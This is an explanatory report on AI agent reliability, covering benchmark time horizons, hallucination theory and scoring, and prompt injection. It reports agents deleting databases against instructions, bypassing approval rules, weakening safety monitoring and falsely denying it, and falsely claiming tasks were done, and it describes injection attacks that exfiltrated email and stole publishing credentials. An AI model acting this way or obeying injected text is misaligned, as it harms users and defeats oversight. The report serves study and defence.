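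Agents performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the data format, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The firm's agent could therefore handle "pay this invoice" reliably but do less well with "settle this bill". On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations for all models, although serious violations were rare.

The study used one set-up for each benchmark, and better software around a model might make it more consistent. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, includes the newer GPT-6 Astra and compares three attempts at each task. On one group of tasks, whatever Astra solved once, it solved all three times. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right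 in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on about 11% of tasks. The agents' failures recurred from one attempt to the next, which points to a shared weakness rather than bad luck.

### How long a task agents can handle

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time a skilled human needs for it. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

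The 27 hours measure how difficult the task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions. The people who set the human times were skilled but new to each task, and someone who already knew the project might have been much quicker.

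Few firms would accept a 50% success rate in bookkeeping, so higher success rates matter more here. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 gave the best public models time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. For the models Metavert lists, the 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio also held for the November tasks, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about three to seven hours.

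METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The existing figures are of little help. A rough calculation puts the 99% horizon at about 44 seconds, compared with 12 hours at 50% success. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so equal steps in log-odds divide the length by equal factors. Going from 50% to 80% success divides the 12 hours by eight. Going from 50% to 99% is about 3.3 times as far in log-odds, so it divides the 12 hours by 8 to the power of 3.3, or nearly 1,000.

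That figure is almost certainly wrong, because the curve doesn't fit short tasks well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. METR expects horizons at higher success levels to grow at a similar rate to the published ones, but the growth rate doesn't show how long those horizons are now.

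Even the 50% horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that plausible errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

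Agents do less well on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use agents. The agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

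Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. His ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam discusses the objection that some delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, the gap between minutes in practice and hours on benchmarks is large enough to matter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

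### Lost data

Some of the most damaging errors involve deletion. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache, a store of temporary files. The agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include the case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 incidents from two public databases. As with the payment to Marlow Paint, the agent took the right kind of action on the wrong target.

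In another case, a coding agent in Cursor deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even an attentive user would have struggled to read the commands in that time, let alone stop them. The backups should have limited the damage, but the agent had access to them too.

These incidents show that such losses happen, but not how often, because the databases depend on public reports and do not record how many tasks agents completed safely. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about frequency.

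### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. It then reported that it had acted "without permission". This was a familiar kind of model error if the agent had lost track of the instruction, but "error" seems too mild a word if the instruction was still in the text it was working from. A full log would show whether the instruction was there, but probably not why the agent disregarded it.

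Other agents have gone too far in trying to finish a job. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. This can be described as a misunderstood goal, because the agent treated a request to look as a request to buy. Amazon's Kiro seems to have understood its goal, which was to fix a bug, but it bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, so whoever allowed that shares the blame.

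By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Later that month, ABC News reported two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

All these cases count as model errors under the broad definition, which includes badly chosen actions. The word "error" suggests that the agent failed at its task, but an agent can also succeed by breaking a rule. Suppose the firm's owner must approve any payment above $5,000, and the agent pays Marlow Print's $8,000 in two instalments of $4,000. The supplier receives the right amount, so a test that checked only whether it had been paid would record a success.

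Benchmarks have this problem too. Metavert reports that METR reviewed tasks longer than eight hours and judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. An agent that gets better at completing tasks might also get better at finding ways around obstacles, including those people put there on purpose. Results on τ-bench are some evidence against this. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke far fewer rules there than older ones, and that each provider's most capable models complied best. But an agent handling an airline booking has less scope to overreach than one working for hours with an engineer's access.

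An agent may do what the user asked by means the user had not allowed. The usual list of mistakes, invented facts, hidden instructions and misleading inputs leaves out this important failure. Some contracts, including Cursor's and JPMorgan Chase's, cover it more clearly than the warnings do. Someone who has read only that an agent can make mistakes will probably check its sums, but may not check whether it followed the firm's rules.

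### What reduces error

The most dependable checks don't rely on the model's own judgement. A coding agent can run a program's tests after each change and try again if one fails. Such checks also help developers train better models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer.

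Payments allow some checks of this kind. Before releasing the $8,000, an ordinary program could compare the name and account number on the invoice with the ledger entry the agent chose. This would catch the mix-up between the Marlows, and a programmer could fix any bug in the program. A second program could add up all payments to one supplier to detect the split invoice.

Automatic checks find only the faults someone thought to look for. The agent in Lovable, a tool for building apps, wrote an access control that let in the people it should have blocked. Wang and colleagues report that the fault reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed it.

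A firm can also have the agent state its confidence and have a person check the doubtful cases. Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their overall success rate. But a model could report 90% confidence in every payment and be right 90% of the time, which wouldn't help a reviewer find the wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

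Where errors will get through anyway, the firm can make them reversible, for example by holding payments for a day, sending deleted files to a recycle bin and saving messages as drafts. These measures must be outside the agent's control, or it may bypass them as Antigravity bypassed the recycle bin. They also work only if someone notices the error in time. A one-day hold won't help if the firm reconciles its accounts once a month, and a longer hold could make its payments late.

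Some actions cannot be fully undone. After a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's code, the agent published a post accusing him of discrimination. The agent's operator could delete the post, but people had already read it. An email that discloses a customer's records also can't be taken back once someone has read it.

Errors of judgement are hard to catch because there may be no agreed answer to check against. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found that agents' results dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

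The firm would face this difficulty if Marlow Print delivered badly printed brochures and the agent had to decide whether to pay in full or dispute the bill. The ledger can confirm the supplier's account number, but it can't show whether a dispute is worth the ill feeling. If the agent chose badly, the firm might not find out until months later, when Marlow Print declined its next order.

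## Hallucination: false statements presented as fact

Nobody can work out Marlow Print's account number from its name. If the invoice omits the number and the agent doesn't look it up, any number the agent supplies is a guess. In the payment call, that guess looks just like a real account number.

### The source and the world

Researchers call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the text supplied to the model, and *extrinsic* if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give examples of both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three, although the word was in the question. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different, incorrect title.

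The difference affects how a firm can check an agent's work. If the invoice says $8,000 and the agent reports $8,800, anyone with the invoice can see the mistake. If the agent says that Marlow Print has gone out of business, someone has to check an outside record, because the invoice doesn't show whether that is true. A statement can also match its source and still be false, as when the agent copies an outdated account number from the ledger.

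Some theoretical work uses a different standard. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework that defines a fact as a statement that occurs in the source of the training text. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Proofs about this kind of hallucination therefore don't always apply to false statements.

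### What agents invent

A chatbot can invent facts about the world. An agent can also invent details of its own work.

An agent may make up a *parameter*, which is a value that a tool call needs, such as an account number, a date or a search term. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test announcement from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a question about "MCP". This clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, but a model might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. That mistake may only waste time, but an agent that makes up an account number can send a payment to a stranger.

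An agent may also invent a tool's result. Suppose the ledger lookup times out and the agent writes that the ledger confirms the account. Later steps may then rely on that claim.

Finally, an agent may falsely report that it has finished a task. Stopping after paying 30 of 40 bills is a model error, but claiming to have paid all 40 is a hallucination. The claim may do more harm than the error, because the firm won't look for the ten unpaid bills until the suppliers complain.

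Invented results and false reports should be easier to catch than false statements about the world. The firm can check the log to see whether the lookup returned anything, and the bank's records to see how many payments went out. An invented parameter is also easy to catch if the real value is in one of the firm's documents or databases.

### Why training produces errors

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offer the best-known explanation of why models hallucinate, which covers both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a vast body of text to produce a base model. Post-training then makes the base model more useful and should make it more truthful. They first argue that pretraining would lead to errors even if every statement in the text were true.

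Their proof compares generating valid statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. A language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might generate. If there are |*E*| possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

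error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of possible valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability threshold and the share of the training text that does.

One of the two mistakes the classifier can make is to accept an error. It does so only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

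Suppose instead that it rejects valid statements because the model gives them too little probability. A well-calibrated model produces statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text. At most |*V*| of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid statements can make up only a small part of that output and the rest must be errors.

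The bound is useful only if the two subtracted terms are small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model mislabels 10% of the items in a test on birthdays, it will get at least 19% of birthdays wrong when it generates them. For a yes-or-no question, |*V*|/|*E*| is at least one, so the bound gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

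They expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would fit the training text better, and pretraining should already have made such a simple improvement. Published results for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, support this. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

### Facts that appear only once

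A classifier does well when valid statements follow a pattern, as correct spellings mostly do. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model must have seen each one to know it. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived an earlier bound for such arbitrary facts, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The bound depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If many facts appear just once, many others probably don't appear at all. Alan Turing used the same reasoning to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be something new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

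The 20% figure is approximate because it leaves out a correction that matters in small samples. The theorem holds with 99% probability after subtracting (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* and other small terms, where *N* is the number of training examples. The first term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples, which would reduce the guaranteed 20% to about 8%, but only half a point for a billion.

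A small supplier's account number is an even harder case than an obscure birthday, because it probably never appears in the training text. Training a larger model won't help, so the model has to get the number from the invoice or the ledger. Better models do fix some other hallucinations. For example, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, correctly counted one D in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out.

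### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

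Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the test demands. A model whose answer is right with probability *p* can expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The result is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently an error) and 9 points at 0.9.

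The firm can work out its own threshold. Suppose a clerk's check of an account number costs $8 in staff time and a wrong payment loses $8,000. Skipping the check saves $8, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong payment is below 8 in 8,000, or 0.1%. The agent should therefore pay without asking only when its confidence is above 99.9%. Kalai and colleagues think matching penalties to real harms in this way is impractical for general tests, because the harms differ between users. They think even somewhat arbitrary thresholds would help, provided the model is told what they are.

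Their argument shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of today's hallucination results from it. Developers can also train for honesty without waiting for better tests. Some testers have begun to change how they score models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's main index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a knowledge test and another 5% to not guessing on the same test. But at least 45% of the index still comes from tests that mark each attempt only as right or wrong. The firm also has a version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets models decline to answer. The original exam was among the nine tests that gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

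### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat both the model and the truth as computable functions, meaning procedures that take a question and return an answer. They count any disagreement between the two as a hallucination. Learning theory shows that no model can learn every computable function, so a model used for every kind of problem will sometimes be wrong.

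*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that, under some set of rules about which answers are acceptable, every language model fails on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. Its main claim, though, is that this isn't a practical problem, because infinitely many inputs can still be a negligible share of what people ask.

Other proofs concern detection. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier argument that a model's detection of its own hallucinations amounts to the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this for all programs. But a firm doesn't need a method that works for every possible statement, and a simple program can check whether an account number is in the ledger.

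The results of Xu and colleagues and of the 2025 paper on negligible hallucinations also depend on counting "I don't know" as a failure. If that reply were acceptable, a model could give it to every input and never state a falsehood, so it would not be true that every model must fail on infinitely many inputs. The theorems therefore show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they don't show that every model must present falsehoods as facts.

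Kalai and colleagues likewise note that someone could easily build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would not hallucinate, provided the database was correct. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and their bound allows an error-free model as long as it is poorly calibrated, as measured by δ.

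Such a system would be of little use for open-ended work. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. A useful agent also has to judge when to abstain, and it can misjudge. Vendors such as SpaceXSI and Splunk are therefore right to warn that their products may hallucinate, but the mathematics doesn't rule out making those products hallucinate much less.

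### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test in its index. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes the original version as 6,000 questions that a language model generated from authoritative sources, covering business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. The current version has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without a search engine or other tools. The instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

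Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

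Astra's 59% is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model fails to answer 300 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it gave 177 wrong answers and declined or only partly answered the other 123. At 4%, it gave 12 wrong answers and declined or only partly answered the other 288.

The rate doesn't measure how many questions the model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures can be used to estimate how each model handled 100 questions and how it would score under heavier penalties for wrong answers. The table includes Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy and net score on the results page.

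| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Score at 1 point per wrong answer | At 3 points | At 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4 | 38 | 54 | 46 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 18 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Fable is clearly the best because it answers far more questions correctly than the others. At three points, Fable, Carbon and Argon are about level. At nine points, which corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, Argon comes first and both Claude models score below zero, so a user would do better not to ask them. The figures are rounded, and one more wrong answer lowers the score in the last column by at least nine points. The models were not told about these heavier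 penalties and might have declined more often if they had been.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable, which puts it between about 65% and 79%. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it would have given between 12 and 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. The same calculation gives Fable a hallucination rate of about 57%, close to Astra's, even though Fable gives only 12 wrong answers per 100 questions.

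The rate can rise as a model improves. If Argon learned the answers to 40 of the 50 questions that it didn't fully answer, it would still give only two wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 4% to about 17%. A model with a low rate isn't necessarily useful, either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%.

Models have improved quickly, though not steadily. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a net score of 13. Fable scored 67 on a harder set of questions, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed those that most models could answer. In September 2026, the firm reported that OpenAI had cut its hallucination rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51%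 with GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra, which had a hallucination rate of 50% on the current version of the test.

These results are at best indirect evidence for the firm in the invoice example, because its agent can open the ledger and has no reason to recall an account number from memory. But the test suggests how a model may behave when a lookup fails, and the leading models differ a great deal in this respect.

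### Teaching models to abstain

Declining to answer reduces hallucination, but it can also mean losing many useful answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each accurately described the people and things they were asked about 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. Some other models declined far more, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, at about half each.

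An agent that stopped for help with half the firm's invoices would save little time. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines to answer tell the user where to find the information. An agent can often look up the information itself, so a well-designed agent might need to ask a person only when the ledger doesn't contain it.

The simplest way to reduce hallucinations is to tell the model to abstain when it lacks evidence. In a 50-question test of three older OpenAI models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that this instruction alone eliminated hallucinations in two of them. The third, GPT-3.5-turbo, still hallucinated on 6% of questions, or 4% with an additional control. The other two also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

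AA-Omniscience includes a similar instruction, but leading models still guess on about half the questions they can't answer. Its task is probably harder, because a model has to judge its own memory, while the older models had to decide whether the evidence in front of them was sufficient. If so, the firm should tell its agent to use only account numbers from the ledger, instead of telling it to pay when it is sure.

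*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) compares other methods, including further training, consistency checks and having several models check one another. A consistency check asks the same question more than once and looks for disagreement. It would have flagged DeepSeek-V3's answers when Kalai and colleagues asked three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates. It fails if the model gives the same false answer each time.

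Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which training a model on new facts at first reduced its hallucinations but later increased them. No abstention method catches a falsehood that the model treats as well established. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) tested a method that checks a model's knowledge for conflicts before the model answers, and found that false facts were the main cause of the remaining errors.

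### Retrieval and checking

*Retrieval* means finding relevant documents and adding them to the text the model works from. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations. It is the obvious remedy for arbitrary facts, since a model given the ledger entry doesn't have to recall or guess the number.

Retrieval doesn't remove the problem entirely. The search may find nothing, and a model trained to guess may then guess. The search may also be for the wrong thing, as in the MCP example, and return a document about something else. Even with the right document, the model can misread or miscopy it. Retrieval also brings in outside text, which may be wrong or written by an attacker.

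Citations make the remaining errors easier to find. If an agent must cite a source for each statement, an ordinary program can check that the source exists and contains any words or numbers quoted from it. A program can also check statements about payments against the ledger, provided the agent cannot edit the ledger.

It is harder to check whether a source supports a claim. A lawyer's memo may cite a real case and quote it accurately but misstate what the court decided. Artificial Analysis checks for such problems in a test of legal work, developed with the software company Harvey, that has 120 private tasks. Assessors compare every piece of work with the source documents, and work with even one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A law firm could apply the same rule before sending out a memo, but someone would have to do the comparison. An AI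 model doing the comparison might miss the same errors as the model that wrote the memo, especially if both had learned from similar text.

The best way to catch an agent falsely reporting that a task is done is to check the result itself. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office work, where an agent's grade depends on the final state of the databases. The firm with the ten unpaid bills could likewise count the payments in its bank records each evening, and it would find the ten missing payments whatever the agent had said.

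Some statements have no record to check them against. Suppose the agent emails Marlow Print to dispute the bill and adds that several customers complained about the brochures. If nobody recorded customers' comments, a program can't tell whether the agent made this up. The firm could have a person read such emails before they go out, but that person would have to know what customers had said or take the time to ask.

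## Prompt injection and why it is hard to rule out

The firm's agent reads each invoice in the same prompt as the firm's own instructions, so anyone who can send the firm an invoice can try to give its agent orders. If the agent obeys, the money may go to a stranger even though the model read every word and number correctly.

### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. A customer might try this on a shop's chatbot to get a refund that the shop's rules forbid. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in something the system will later read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's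 model will approve it. The applicant never has access to the recruiter's system. The text can also arrive in a picture or a voice recording, as Saburov (2026) notes in *Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models*.

The firm in the invoice example mainly has to worry about indirect injection, because outsiders write to the firm and not to its agent.

A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get output that the vendor has forbidden, such as instructions for making a drug. The user is the attacker, so no third party need be involved. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept confusing it with jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as combining untrusted text with a trusted prompt from an application's developer, and jailbreaking as trying to defeat the safety filters built into the model (quoted in maxime.sh,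 *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as an injection if the user's message imitates text with more authority, such as the system builder's instructions.

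A product sold as "prompt injection protection" may stop jailbreaks but do little about hidden text in invoices, so buyers should ask which attacks it covers. A contract can reasonably forbid users from jailbreaking an agent, but it can't reasonably require them to keep out hidden instructions, because they don't control what strangers send them.

Some attacks need no trick. In June 2026, Willison discussed reports that hackers had taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to link the accounts to new email addresses. He thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, because the bot was able to give away accounts and the hackers only had to ask.

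### How the problem got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to do something else, and GPT-3 followed it instead. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Three days after that, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

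Willison knew how to prevent many other kinds of attack, but he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no idea how to prevent prompt injection reliably.

These early attacks were direct. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect attacks, at a time when companies were starting to connect models to search engines and email. It showed that an attacker could plant text where someone else's model would read it. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person using the model. One target was Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that could read the page open in a user's browser. Even text on the page that the user couldn't see could steer the chatbot.

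They pointed out that such attacks required less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning. They also predicted that injected text could spread by itself, for example if an email assistant copied it into the messages it sent. In July 2026, Willison reported that the researcher Håkon Måløy had found a way to make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy hidden instructions from one document into the next. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published the details, but still had no fix that covered every version of the attack.

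### Incidents in deployed products

Most public cases of prompt injection are demonstrations by researchers. In January 2026, Willison described a flaw in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. If a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email could make the assistant send an outsider the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it. Willison mentions no victims. In July, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Claude for Chrome was among the targets.

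Criminals have also used prompt injection. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had another agent sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its public code page. A researcher, Adnan Khan, discovered that text in a report's title could make this agent run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish new versions of its product. Khan told Cline, but the company didn't act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorized version. This version installed the AI agent OpenClaw on users' computers but did nothing worse.

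*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler also found live websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. This proves that people are attempting such attacks, but not that any agent has sent money.

Willison had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, and in August he still hoped to be wrong. The lack of a disaster is some evidence that defences have improved, but it may also mean that few attackers have seriously tried. The security researcher Johann Rehberger warns that organizations mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, and give agents more freedom each time nothing goes wrong.

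### One stream of text

The model receives the prompt as one long sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. Developers add labels to show where each part came from. Training teaches the model to put the system builder's instructions above the user's, and to use information from a web page or an invoice without obeying instructions in it. But nothing in the model enforces these priorities. The labels are part of the same sequence, and the model may ignore them.

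Ye and colleagues investigated why the labels fail. They took passages of ordinary web text and labelled each one in turn as system text, a user's message, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and a tool's output. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because each passage's text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

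Next they tested text that sounded like a user's message but was labeled as tool output, which is how an order hidden in an invoice would reach the firm's agent. In three of the models, the probe put the probability that the text came from the user at 79% to 88%, when it should have identified the text as tool output. How the text sounded affected the models more than its label did. This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probe found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most.

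This explanation doesn't rule out a cure. Ye and colleagues argue that current training mostly teaches models to recognize familiar attacks, which does little against new ones. They think developers will have to keep patching one attack after another unless models learn to perceive the true source of text, but they don't prove that models can't learn this.

### Why the database cure doesn't carry over

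Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an earlier and similar problem with databases. Many programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor has typed, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does.

Programmers solved the problem with *parameterized queries*. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. If someone types a command where a supplier's name should go, the database searches for a supplier with that name.

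In 2022 Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data separately. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for them, but text in the data field could still override the instructions. By April 2023 he thought separating them would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models were then designed.

The NCSC has also become more pessimistic. It once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C, one of its technical directors, now calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect the same kind of fix. Programmers can enforce the separation between commands and data in a database because it handles them differently, but a language model only predicts the next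 token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, train the model to give it less weight or scan it for attacks, but these methods impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an order in endless ways.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on their behalf. For example, a fraudster who can't move a firm's money might try to get the firm's agent to move it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix this one. Builders should therefore assume that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow, and use ordinary software to limit what those tools can do. If the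 remaining risk is too great, he says, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

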